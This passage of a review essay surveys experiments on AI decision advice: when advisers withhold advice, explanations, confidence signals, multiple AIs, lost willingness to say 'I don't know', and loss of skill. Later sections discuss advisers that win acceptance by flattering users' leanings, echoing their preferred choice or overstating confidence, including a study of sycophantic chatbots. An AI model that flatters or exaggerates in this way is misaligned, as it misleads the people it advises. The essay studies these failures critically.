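Some evidence suggests that lost trust isn't the whole explanation. In the abstention experiment, acceptance declined even when every recommendation was appropriate, so participants can't have been reacting only to bad advice. Either redundancy or limited capacity could produce that decline.

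## Experiments that gave people less advice

The direct way to test these models is to give some people less advice and see whether they accept it more often. In such experiments they often have, but their decisions have improved only if the adviser withheld advice in the right cases.

### Five ways of advising on pretrial release

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked 1,096 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to predict whether defendants awaiting trial would miss their court date or be arrested again. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants, with details such as age, charge and criminal record, and estimated each defendant's risk to the nearest 10%. Courts had released all of the defendants, so the researchers knew what had happened in each case.

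A risk algorithm supplied the advice, always after the person's first prediction. Participants were in one of five groups, chosen at random:

- The first group received no advice.
- The second always saw the algorithm's prediction.
- The third saw it at random, with a probability of 30% each time.
- The fourth saw it when a learned policy expected it to be better than their own.
- The fifth saw it exactly when it *was* closer to what the defendant did. No real adviser could know this, so the group shows how much perfect timing might achieve.

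To train the learned policy, Noti and Chen used 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made without advice in an earlier experiment. They labelled a case "advise" if the algorithm's prediction was closer to the outcome than the person's, which happened 33% of the time, and "don't advise" otherwise. They enlarged the data with copies of each defendant up to three years older or younger, and with simulated predictions. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the label from the defendant's description, the algorithm's prediction and the person's prediction. The policy gave advice when the estimated probability of "advise" was above 0.42, which was true of a third of the training cases.

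This policy is much simpler than the models in the previous section. It doesn't predict whether the person will accept the advice, and it ignores any effect of the advice on their attention later.

The researchers scored each prediction in two ways, counting a violation as 1 and no violation as 0. The linear score was 1 minus the gap between the prediction and the outcome, and the quadratic score was 1 minus the square of that gap. They also treated any prediction above 30% as a forecast that the defendant would violate the terms of release. Accepting the advice here means adopting the algorithm's exact figure.

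| Advice | Linear score | Quadratic score | Acceptance | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.560 | 0.719 | – | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Always | 0.578 | 0.770 | 30.5% | 41.8% | 38.0% |
| Random timing | 0.578 | 0.755 | 68.3% | 43.6% | 39.4% |
| Learned timing | 0.622 | 0.781 | 73.5% | 51.4% | 22.9% |
| Perfect timing | 0.653 | 0.825 | 72.3% | 37.5% | 19.6% |

Learned timing beat constant advice by 0.044 on the linear score but only 0.011 on the quadratic score. The quadratic score is the better guide because people can raise their linear score by understating risk. If a defendant's true risk is 30%, predicting 30% gives an expected linear score of 0.58, while predicting zero gives 0.70. The expected quadratic score is 0.79 for predicting 30% and 0.70 for predicting zero.

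About 33% of the defendants in the experiment committed a violation, so predicting zero for everyone would have given a linear score of about 0.67, higher than even the group with perfect timing. Predicting 30% for everyone would have given a quadratic score of about 0.78, the same as the group with learned timing. Well-timed advice therefore brought people up to roughly the level of someone who never read the descriptions. The algorithm scored only 0.80, which suggests that the task is very hard.

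### More missed violations

Per 100 defendants, learned timing led to about 10 fewer false alarms than constant advice, but 3 more missed violations. It was therefore better only if missing a violation is less than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. For the judge in the earlier example, who considered freeing a reoffender three times as bad as jailing someone harmless, the two approaches would be nearly equally good.

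The labels in the training data probably explain this pattern. The outcome is always 0 or 1, and most defendants commit no violation, so the lower of the two risk predictions is usually closer to the outcome. A policy trained to predict whether the algorithm or the person will be closer would therefore give advice mainly when the algorithm's prediction is lower than the person's.

Suppose the person estimates a risk at 10%, the algorithm estimates it at 40%, and the true risk is 40%. Accepting the advice would raise the person's expected quadratic score from 0.67 to 0.76. But in 60% of such cases the event won't happen and the person's estimate will be closer to the outcome, so the policy would withhold the advice. Fok and Weld's objection to judging reliance by outcomes applies here to the adviser. Training the policy to predict how much the advice would improve the quadratic score would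 avoid the problem.

### Why random silence did not improve accuracy

People who received advice at random accepted more than twice as large a share of it as people who always received it, yet their predictions were no better on the linear score and worse on the quadratic one. The reason is that random silence withheld most of the useful advice. The table divides all predictions by whether the person saw the algorithm's figure and whether that figure was closer to the outcome than their own:

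| | Always | Random timing | Learned timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice given, algorithm closer | 42% | 13% | 24% |
| Advice given, algorithm no closer | 58% | 12% | 13% |
| Silence, algorithm closer | 0% | 30% | 13% |
| Silence, algorithm no closer | 0% | 45% | 50% |

If people accepted good and bad advice at the same rate, constant advice led them to adopt a better prediction in about 13% of cases and one that was no better in up to 18%. The figures were about 9% and up to 8% under random timing, and about 18% and up to 10% under learned timing. Random timing doubled the acceptance rate but gave useful advice only a third as often as constant advice, so people adopted a better prediction less often.

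The reason acceptance doubled is less clear. The instructions told people in the random group that chance decided when they would get advice, so they had no reason to think that a message marked an important case. But they differed from the group that always received advice in more than how often they got it. Their messages came from "your algorithmic assistant", and they then chose between accepting the advice and editing their prediction. The always-advised group chose between updating their prediction and staying with it. People in a hurry might therefore have accepted the advice if they were in the random group and kept their own prediction if they were in the always-advised group.

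In the groups with learned and perfect timing, the message also warned that the person's current prediction was "likely to have high error". This warning raised acceptance little, if at all, as the differences between these groups and the random group were not statistically significant.

Noti and Chen therefore looked within the random group, where everyone saw the same kind of message but some people happened to receive more of them. The more often people received advice, the less of it they accepted, with a correlation of −0.23. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. It is weak, accounting for about 5% of the variation between people, and the causation could partly run the other way. People received no advice when their first prediction matched the algorithm's. Those who readily adopted the algorithm's figures may have learned to predict similar ones, and so received less advice.

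Noti and Chen calculate that extending the trend to people who receive advice every time could explain the low acceptance in the always-advised group. But people in the random group received advice on about a quarter of their predictions on average, so the calculation extrapolates far beyond most of the data.

Constant advice also changed what people did before they saw it. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero. People predicted zero in 10.5% of cases without advice and 11.0% with learned timing, but in only 2.2% when they always saw the algorithm's figure. Predictions of zero tended to be more accurate than people's other predictions, so people who imitated the algorithm gave up some of their better predictions. Most of the models treat the baseline policy as fixed, but here it shifted within 50 decisions.

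### Silence and people who think they are experts

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* reports an experiment in which withholding AI advice helped only some people. The analysis covers 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance, such as how to invest $5,000 or which debts to refinance. Each question had two good answers and two or three poor ones. People answered, saw a message from an AI and could then change their answer. They never learned whether their answers were good.

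About half of the participants received advice from the AI every time. The others saw "No advice available" on two randomly chosen questions out of the middle four. The instructions told this second group that the AI would give advice only when it was highly valuable. Everyone received advice on the last two questions, and it always recommended a good answer that the person had not chosen.

Before the experiment, participants rated their own financial skills. The researchers call the top 30% "experts", though this is purely a measure of self-image. The results differed sharply between them and the rest:

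| | Self-rated experts, always advised | Self-rated experts, some silence | Others, always advised | Others, some silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance, last two questions | 38.2% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Burden of weighing the advice (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Final accuracy, middle four questions | 85% | 82% | 93% | 84% |
| Final accuracy, last two questions | 78% | 87% | 90% | 85% |

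The difference between the two kinds of people is statistically significant, but the fall among the others is not significant on its own. Acceptance averaged 64% across everyone, with or without silence. A company that tested an abstaining adviser and looked only at the average across all its users might conclude that silence had no effect.

The difference depended on people's confidence rather than their competence. It grew as the researchers raised the bar for "expert", and it disappeared when they replaced self-rated skill with the number of questions people had answered correctly. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign how people saw themselves, and to find enough people at both extremes, they recruited some who had trading accounts and some who had little say in their household's finances. The self-rated experts may therefore have differed from the rest in other ways that affect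 how they take advice.

Among self-rated experts, acceptance rose slightly after the first silence, from 61% to 67%. Among those who always received advice, it fell from 57% to 41% after the equivalent point. These figures cover only questions that people first answered wrongly. The final 26-point gap is significant, but the fall under constant advice is only marginally so (p = 0.08), and the comparison uses 182 answers.

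The paper attributes the effect to cognitive burden, the effort of reconciling the AI's advice with one's own judgment. Self-rated experts reported less burden when the AI was sometimes silent, but the paper estimates that this accounts for 2.3 of the 15 percentage points by which their acceptance differed. Participants also rated the burden after the last question, so people who had just accepted the advice may have remembered it as easier to deal with.

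The accuracy results are mixed. Self-rated experts who had experienced silence got more of the last two questions right, 87% against 78%. Six of those nine points were already present in their first answers, before they saw the advice. The researchers adjusted for this in an analysis they call exploratory and still found a significant difference between self-rated experts and the rest.

When the AI stayed silent, people answered less accurately, because it was withholding good advice. Over the last six questions, self-rated experts scored about the same overall, while the others averaged nearly half a correct answer fewer. A real adviser would do better, since it would try to withhold only doubtful or unnecessary advice.

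### What the comparison group received

The people who always received advice got two extra messages, on two of the middle questions. In these messages, the AI recommended a good answer other than the one they had picked, even if theirs was just as good. The researchers chose this kind of advice because an abstaining adviser would leave it out. All the advice was correct in the sense that it recommended a good answer, but some of it argued against another good answer for no benefit.

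By the end of the sixth question, the adviser had disagreed with people in the always-advised group 3.05 times on average, and with people in the other group 1.02 times. Withholding advice therefore removed about two disagreements per person, at least one of which was usually needless. Someone confident in their knowledge of finance could reasonably conclude that an adviser that disputes good answers is not worth listening to, which would be a loss of trust in the adviser's relevance rather than fatigue.

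The researchers rejected this explanation, mainly because always-advised experts who had more disagreements with the AI were no less likely to accept advice later. But everyone in the group received the two built-in contradictions, so some people had more disagreements than others only because they made more mistakes on the remaining questions, where the AI was right to correct them. The test therefore shows at most that useful corrections don't make people less likely to accept advice later.

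The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from 55 people. Its margin of error is wide enough that two extra disagreements could explain the whole difference between the groups. Two further tests also count disagreements without separating needless ones from useful ones.

Needless contradiction can't be the whole explanation, because the other participants received it too and still accepted 73% of the advice on the last two questions. Those participants may have been less sure that their first answers were good. It would help to have a third group in which the AI always responded but confirmed good answers. If self-rated experts in that group kept accepting advice, the problem was contradiction, whereas if they accepted less, it was the number of messages.

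### Learning which help suits whom

Besides deciding whether to speak, an adviser can choose what form of help to give. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Modiste, a system that learns which form of help suits a new user while that person works. It uses a contextual bandit, a method that tries different options and gradually favours those that have worked in similar cases. After each decision, Modiste records the form of help and whether the person was right. Its more successful version uses the most similar earlier cases to estimate how likely the person is to make a mistake with each form of help. It then picks the form with the lowest estimate, after adjusting the estimates to favour forms it has seldom tried.

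Bhatt and colleagues tested Modiste with 80 people. In one task, 30 of them identified animals in 100 images, either alone, with a model's prediction or with a summary of other people's answers. The researchers had corrupted the images so that each kind of help was reliable for some animals and not for others. By the last ten images, people using Modiste made fewer mistakes than people who always got the same help or whose help followed a single policy for everyone. But each group had only five people, and the researchers had designed the task so that switching between forms of help would reduce mistakes.

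The other task was less artificial. Fifty people answered 60 questions on biology, computer science, mathematics and US foreign policy, with or without answers from GPT-3.5. Modiste often learned to hide the model's answers from people who were good at mathematics, the model's weak subject. People did better with Modiste than alone, but no better than people who always saw the model's answers. Current models are far better at mathematics, so there would be even less reason to hide their answers today.

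In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) chose between giving participants no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. Participants read about a fictional person and decided which of two sets of exercises would suit that person better. For example, someone who wants to become more flexible should do pilates or yoga instead of running.

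The researchers randomly varied the form of help they gave 142 people, then applied Q-learning to the records to find the best form for each of 64 situations. A situation combined the topic of the question, the person's knowledge and record so far, whether the AI was right, and the person's "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy thinking. The researchers designed one set of policies to help people make correct decisions and another to improve how well they later did without help.

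In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants who received help according to the accuracy policies made significantly more correct decisions than those who received any other kind of support, including those shown a recommendation and explanation every time. Harvard's engineering school said in a 2026 press release that in many cases people and AI together also outperformed either alone.

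However, these policies used information that no real adviser has. Buçinca and colleagues meant to include the AI's uncertainty in each situation, but for simplicity they used whether its recommendation was correct, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Using this information also makes complementarity easy to achieve. The AI in these experiments was wrong on 28.6% of questions. Suppose someone is right 65% of the time alone and follows every recommendation they see. If they always saw a recommendation, they would score 71%, the same as the AI. If the system hid only the wrong recommendations, they would score 90% without ever judging the advice. The experiments show that people benefit when a system withholds bad advice, but they don't show how well a system could do this using its own uncertain estimates.

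The policies aimed at learning were less successful. Only people with a low need for cognition learned more from them than from the accuracy policies, and only in the first experiment. The larger experiment did not reproduce the result.

In the records, people with a low need for cognition also seldom pressed the button to see the AI's suggestion, while those with a high need for cognition were more than twice as likely to press it. When an AI gives advice only on request, people who don't ask get none, so it could end up helping mainly those who already enjoy thinking the problem through.

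### Telling fatigue from other explanations

Advice fatigue is a fall in attention or acceptance caused by the amount of earlier advice. None of these experiments demonstrates it, because none shows that acceptance falls as messages accumulate while their quality, relevance and wording stay the same.

Everyone in Noti and Chen's random group made 50 predictions, so people who received advice more often also received more of it in total. If they valued rare advice more, the difference in acceptance should appear as soon as they could tell how rare it was, and then stay constant. If they were getting tired, the difference should keep growing. The data are public, so anyone could compare early and late predictions to see which happened.

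The abstention experiment does follow acceptance over time, and it found little sign that giving advice less often made it more credible. Self-rated experts were no more confident in the AI's recommendations after it had sometimes given none. But the fall in their acceptance could come from too many messages, needless contradiction, or both. The fall also occurred in people who considered themselves experts, whereas in the engagement model in *When not to help*, redundant advice reduces everyone's engagement at the same rate.

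Relevance is the best-supported reason to stay silent, but the evidence is for better decisions, not higher acceptance. Learned timing led to clearly more accurate decisions than random timing, but did not significantly raise acceptance. Modiste and the accuracy policies of Buçinca and colleagues also chose help only for its effect on the current decision, so any gains from these systems did not come from planning to save people's attention for later.

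The sessions were also very short. Noti and Chen's participants spent about 22 minutes on the task, and the abstention experiment took about 15 minutes and included at most eight pieces of advice. The programmers in Mozannar and colleagues' data had each seen more than 300 suggestions on average. Participants in experiments are also paid to read what appears on the screen, have no other work to get back to and usually can't switch the adviser off, so a fall in acceptance may reflect boredom with the task as much as with the advice. A single session also can't show whether attention recovers overnight, or whether people eventually stop reading messages such as "No advice available" too.

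## Experiments on accepting good advice and refusing bad

Well-timed advice can still be wrong, so people have to decide which advice to accept. Designers try to help by adding explanations, confidence figures or further opinions. People can become more accurate just by accepting more advice from an AI that is more accurate than they are, so experiments on these features have to measure separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

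### Explanations and separate assessments

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 real listings, with photographs and specifications, and saw a verdict from GPT-5.1. Three car experts had decided the right answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the AI was right on 75% of them. Some participants also saw what the AI concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, some saw a written explanation, and some saw the explanation along with the separate conclusions.

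Participants answered once, with the advice in view, so the table shows how often they agreed with the AI, not how often they changed their minds.

| What people saw | Agreed with right advice | Agreed with wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 68% | 56% | 62% |
| Verdict and separate assessments | 72% | 64% | 63% |
| Verdict and explanation | 72% | 60% | 64% |
| All of these | 77% | 65% | 67% |

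The gap between the first two columns measures how well people told right advice from wrong. It was about 12 points when they saw only the verdict and 13 when they saw everything, so nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from agreeing with the AI more often. Anyone who agreed with every verdict would have scored 75%, higher than any group's score. If the participants had been better judges of car prices than the AI, the same increase in agreement would probably have made them less accurate.

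When the separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications matched, showing them raised agreement with right advice from 71% to 80% and with wrong advice from 62% to 75%. When they conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. People seem to have taken a match as confirmation, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments matched. Both assessments also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. In a real system, conflict might well be a sign of error, and people might learn to use it if they found out the right answers, which these participants never did.

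Explanations looked slightly more helpful. They raised agreement with right advice from 70% to 75%, while agreement with wrong advice rose only from 60% to 62%, which could be chance. But the difference between those two effects could also be chance, so this is weak evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. The explanations gave the AI's reasons for its verdict but no new way to check the price, the limitation that Fok and Weld identified.

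Explanations also had little effect in a task with no right answer. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension among 11 investment products. The employees then saw an AI's portfolio and could revise their own. Their bonus depended on simulated returns. GPT-4 Turbo had produced an aggressive portfolio and GPT-4o a cautious one from the same product information. The researchers randomly assigned each employee one of these portfolios without naming the model, and gave half of the employees a short written explanation.

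On average, people moved 41% of the way to the portfolio they saw, and they followed the aggressive and the cautious one about equally closely. The two groups' final portfolios differed by 32% of the gap between the recommendations when people saw no rationale, and by 41% when they saw one. The increase from 32% to 41% could be due to chance (p = 0.18), but the experiment was too small to rule out a worthwhile effect. The two portfolios came from different models, and people who happened to see the aggressive one ended up with 14 percentage points more of their pension in high-risk products, with no detectable improvement in return relative to the risk they took.

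Many of them also misjudged the advice. About 27% believed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3%. These overconfident people moved 14% of the way to the AI's portfolio, compared with 26% for everyone else. But the researchers asked about these beliefs only after the decision, so some people may have been justifying their choice.

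### Confidence that varies with the case

An AI's confidence figure can help people judge a particular case if the AI tends to be more confident when it is right. Li and Steyvers (2025) call this tendency metacognitive sensitivity in *Beyond Accuracy*. They measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer comes with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.5 the confidence is uninformative, and at 1 it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

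In their experiment, 110 people watched 100 short animations of coloured dots and said which of four colours was the most common. They answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, could revise, and then learned the right answer. Each person worked with one of five simulated AIs:

| AI accuracy | Sensitivity | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
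| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

The last column applies Li and Steyvers' formula to someone who is right 55% of the time and equally sure on every case. This ideal user accepts the AI's answer whenever its confidence implies that it is more likely to be right than they are, and otherwise keeps their own:

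final accuracy = P(AI confident enough and right) + P(AI not confident enough) × person's accuracy

For the fourth AI, this gives 0.636 + 0.342 × 0.55, or about 82%. People can do slightly better than the formula because their own confidence also varies from case to case.

Among AIs that were right 66% of the time, people beat the AI by 1 point when they used the least sensitive one and by 12 when they used the most sensitive, so better confidence signals produced more complementarity. An AI that was right only 55% of the time but had highly informative confidence helped people more than the three less sensitive AIs that were right 66% of the time, so a designer choosing between it and those three by accuracy alone would have picked a worse adviser.

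Li and Steyvers do not report separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, but the scores set limits on these rates. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, then in 31% of all cases the fourth AI was right and people would have been wrong without it. They gained 25 points, so they must have accepted its advice in at least four fifths of those cases, and in more if they also accepted any wrong advice.

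These participants had two advantages that most users lack. They learned the right answer every time, so they could work out what the confidence figures meant, and their AI had a sensitivity of 0.99, so its confidence figures almost always revealed its mistakes. With a sensitivity of 0.76, the gain over the AI alone was only 3 points. Raising sensitivity is also harder than correcting general overconfidence, because it usually requires changing the model or its training, while engineers can often fix overconfidence by rescaling the figures afterwards.

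People respond to an AI's stated certainty, whether or not it is informative. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI stated higher certainty. The kind of explanation they saw, if any, made no difference to their confidence or to how much they felt they relied on the AI.

### Several AI advisers

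Another way to show uncertainty is to ask several AIs and let people see whether they agree. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people in Japan advice from one, three or five AIs on 50 cases. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet their partner again. People were right about 64% of the time before seeing advice, and each AI was right 70% of the time. The table gives the share of right and wrong contrary advice that people accepted, in per cent, where "advice" means the majority view:

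| Task | One AI | Three AIs | Three, unanimous | Three, split | Five AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 59 / 51 | 65 / 62 | 90 / 79 | 46 / 40 | 69 / 49 |
| Reoffending | 36 / 27 | 43 / 32 | 54 / 58 | 31 / 25 | 42 / 27 |
| Dating | 42 / 44 | 48 / 42 | 59 / 68 | 37 / 35 | 40 / 39 |

The number of AIs made no significant difference to either rate. Three AIs led to more accurate decisions than one on income (74% against 71%) and dating (68% against 64%), but five AIs were not significantly better than one on either task. Some of the gain from three AIs probably came from better advice, since a majority can be right when one member is wrong. If the AIs' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 78% of the time with three AIs and 84% with five. But the researchers trained all the AIs on the same 500 cases, so the AIs would have shared many mistakes.

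People accepted both right and wrong advice more often when the AIs were unanimous. Accepting more advice in those cases was sensible because, unlike in the car experiment, the AIs were right more often when they all agreed. But people were poor at telling when a unanimous panel was wrong. In two of the three tasks, they accepted wrong unanimous advice slightly more often than right unanimous advice, although there were too few such cases to show a real difference.

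When one of five AIs disagreed with the rest, acceptance of contrary advice fell from 67% to 38% in the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% in the dating task. When the panel split three to two, advice no longer improved accuracy significantly in any task. In a further experiment with 88 people, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the AIs names, faces and a conversational tone, which changed neither accuracy nor acceptance.

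### When people stop saying "I don't know"

In all of these experiments people had to choose an answer. Outside the laboratory they can often leave a question unanswered, and advice can make them less willing to do so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that the AI they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

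People declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions without AI, depending on the experiment, but only between 1% and 8% with it, whether they had to ask for the advice or it appeared automatically. When nothing was at stake, people with AI answered 9% of questions correctly, compared with 28% for people without it, so they must have given up many right answers they would have reached alone. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people's confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI.

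In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Those with AI asked for advice slightly less often and answered more accurately than people with AI who had no money at stake, but they still seldom declined. In the experiment that reminded participants of the payments before every question, people without AI got 27% right and declined 41%, while people with AI got 16% right and declined 8%. Over six questions, people lost an average of 3 cents without AI and 36 cents with it.

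Under these payments, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. People with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of about 74, so answering made sense by their own estimates, but the advice had made them much too confident. Participants had no way of knowing that the AI was nearly always wrong. By Fok and Weld's standard, people whose chatbots usually get facts right may have been reasonable to trust this one about a film, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the AI was wrong too often for participants to have been sensibly delegating.

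Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right. Stronger models are also right more often than Step 3.5 Flash on most of these six questions. But for advisers that make mistakes, the experiments show a harm that the usual measures miss. When a person would otherwise have declined to answer, the advice replaced a decision to wait or look further, rather than a better answer.

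### Rewarding an adviser for acceptance

Acceptance is easy to record, so it is a tempting target for training an adviser. But if people accept whatever already looks best to them, as in the switching model, the surest way to have advice accepted is to recommend what they would have chosen anyway. Suppose someone is choosing between four suppliers and β is 2:

| Supplier | Value the person sees | True value | Chance of acceptance | Expected value if recommended |
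|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (first choice) | 6.0 | 4 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| B | 5.9 | 3 | 0.45 | 3.6 |
| C | 5.5 | 7 | 0.27 | 4.8 |
| D | 4.0 | 10 | 0.02 | 4.1 |

An adviser rewarded for every acceptance recommends A, which changes nothing. If the reward counts only contrary advice, as the acceptance rate does, the adviser recommends B, because it looks almost as good to the person as A, and this leaves the person worse off on average. Recommending C does the most good, although the person will refuse it nearly three times out of four.

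An adviser can also get people to accept its advice by changing how it presents it. In the car experiment, showing two matching assessments would have raised the reward of an adviser rewarded for acceptance, whether or not the verdict was right. Overstating its confidence would probably work too, and would remove the only signal in these experiments that clearly helped people tell good advice from bad.

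### Flattering advice

Rewarding acceptance could also produce advisers that flatter people by supporting whatever they already want to do. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested how such advice affects choices. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. They said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked for about three minutes with one of two chatbots before deciding. One behaved like an ordinary consumer chatbot, and the researchers had told the other to help people feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards.

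Even the ordinary chatbot was flattering, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the original gap. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% expected such a chatbot to push these people further apart. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. People learned something from the 38% of considerations that went against their leaning, and from facts they hadn't known.

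With the more flattering chatbot, 77% of considerations supported the person's leaning, and the benefit disappeared. People's choices were about as far apart as if they had talked to nobody. This chatbot would score highly on a measure of how often people do what their adviser supported, even though it had almost no average effect on their choices.

However, users rated the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although this difference was only marginally significant. Training on users' ratings might therefore not make chatbots more flattering than they are now. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found that all of them favoured what the user was already leaning towards, with no upward trend since 2024.

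The average effect may hide harm in particular settings. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) in which people who talked to a flattering AI about a personal conflict became less willing to repair it than people who talked to one designed not to flatter. The 30 decisions behind the average effect were mostly standard economic problems, where an outside view is obviously useful, and the three-minute conversations were much shorter than those people have about their relationships.

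### What people can do afterwards

Accepting correct advice improves the decision at hand but can leave people less able to decide well without it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines this effect as the difference between how well people decide once the advice is gone and how well they would have decided had they never received it. Comparing the same people before and after they receive advice is not enough, because they may have changed for other reasons.

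The strongest evidence comes from randomised experiments in which the comparison group never had AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people GPT-5 while they practised fractions. The AI had the solutions, so people could ask it for the answers. They then lost access to the AI without warning and had three more problems to solve alone. In the first experiment, they solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while the group that had practised without AI solved 74% and skipped 11%.

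That gap is probably too large because of how the researchers excluded people. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants with AI could reach three by copying its answers. The rule removed 43 of 163 people from the group without AI but only 6 of 191 from the group with it. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a test taken before practice, which left 585 people in the analysis. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but was still significant, while the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

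How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who mostly asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. People chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain the gap, although they had done about equally well beforehand. The session lasted only 15 minutes and right answers earned no extra pay, so the lower scores may come more from missed practice and less willingness to try than from any loss of existing skill.

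The effect can be larger in schools. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial in which Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of about 1,000 high-school pupils unrestricted use of GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those pupils did 48% better than the others during practice, then 17% worse in an exam without it. Liu and colleagues note that a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm.

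Other results are less clear. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with cheap AI help, expensive AI help or none. Once the help was gone, all three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle and the no-help group took 92.

The best-known medical evidence is weaker. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a study of 19 experienced endoscopists by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). After hospitals introduced AI for colonoscopies, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. But the patients differed between the two periods, and two related measures, including the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to lost skill.

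### A better objective

Designers who reward acceptance can reply that rejected advice helps nobody. Supplier D is the best choice in the example, but an adviser that insists on recommending D will change the person's mind only about once in fifty attempts. Rewarding only the quality of the recommendation is therefore a mistake too.

An adviser can allow for acceptance without being rewarded for it. Its objective could be:

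P(accept) × (value of advised choice − value of person's own choice) − cost of attention + change in what the person can later do alone

Value is measured by the person's own goals. The objective multiplies the probability that the person accepts the advice by how much the advice improves on their own choice, so persuading someone to accept worse advice lowers the adviser's score, and agreeing with them adds nothing. If the person would otherwise have declined to answer, declining counts as their own choice. Leaving aside attention and skill, recommending supplier C scores highest on this objective.

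The right weight for the last term depends on the person. A pupil needs to do fractions without help, and a doctor may have to work when the system is down, so a hint can be better for them than an answer. Someone who files an insurance claim once in ten years may reasonably want only the answer.

This objective is harder to measure than acceptance because the adviser has to estimate what the person would have done alone, and outcomes can take years to appear or never appear. Designers could withhold advice in a random sample of low-stakes cases and compare the results. If they also included a group that had never had the advice, they could see whether the advice had changed people's unaided skill. Where there is no right answer, they could ask people later whether they had achieved what they wanted.

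Rewarding an adviser for outcomes also leaves it a reason to exaggerate. An adviser that was sure of supplier D could overstate the evidence to get D accepted, and would usually be rewarded for it. People would then no longer be able to tell its strong advice from its weak advice. Designers should therefore also score its stated confidence against how often it is right, whether or not anyone accepts the advice.

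## Records of advice systems in use

Most of the experiments described so far lasted less than an hour, and participants had little else to attend to. Clinics, shops, warehouses and software companies have records of weeks or years of real work, which can show whether people stop responding as advice accumulates. These records are harder to interpret than experiments because they rarely show what people would have done with less advice or none.

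### Alerts in primary care

Medical software has long given doctors automatic advice, mostly from fixed rules rather than AI. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings that a drug might interact with another drug or cause an allergic reaction. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings. The 19% probably overstates the reminders' influence. Reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record, so some that were accepted only confirmed what the clinician already planned to do.

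Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations of alert fatigue. One is overload, in which clinicians receive too much information to tell useful alerts from useless ones. The other is desensitisation, in which people stop responding to a message because they have seen it many times.

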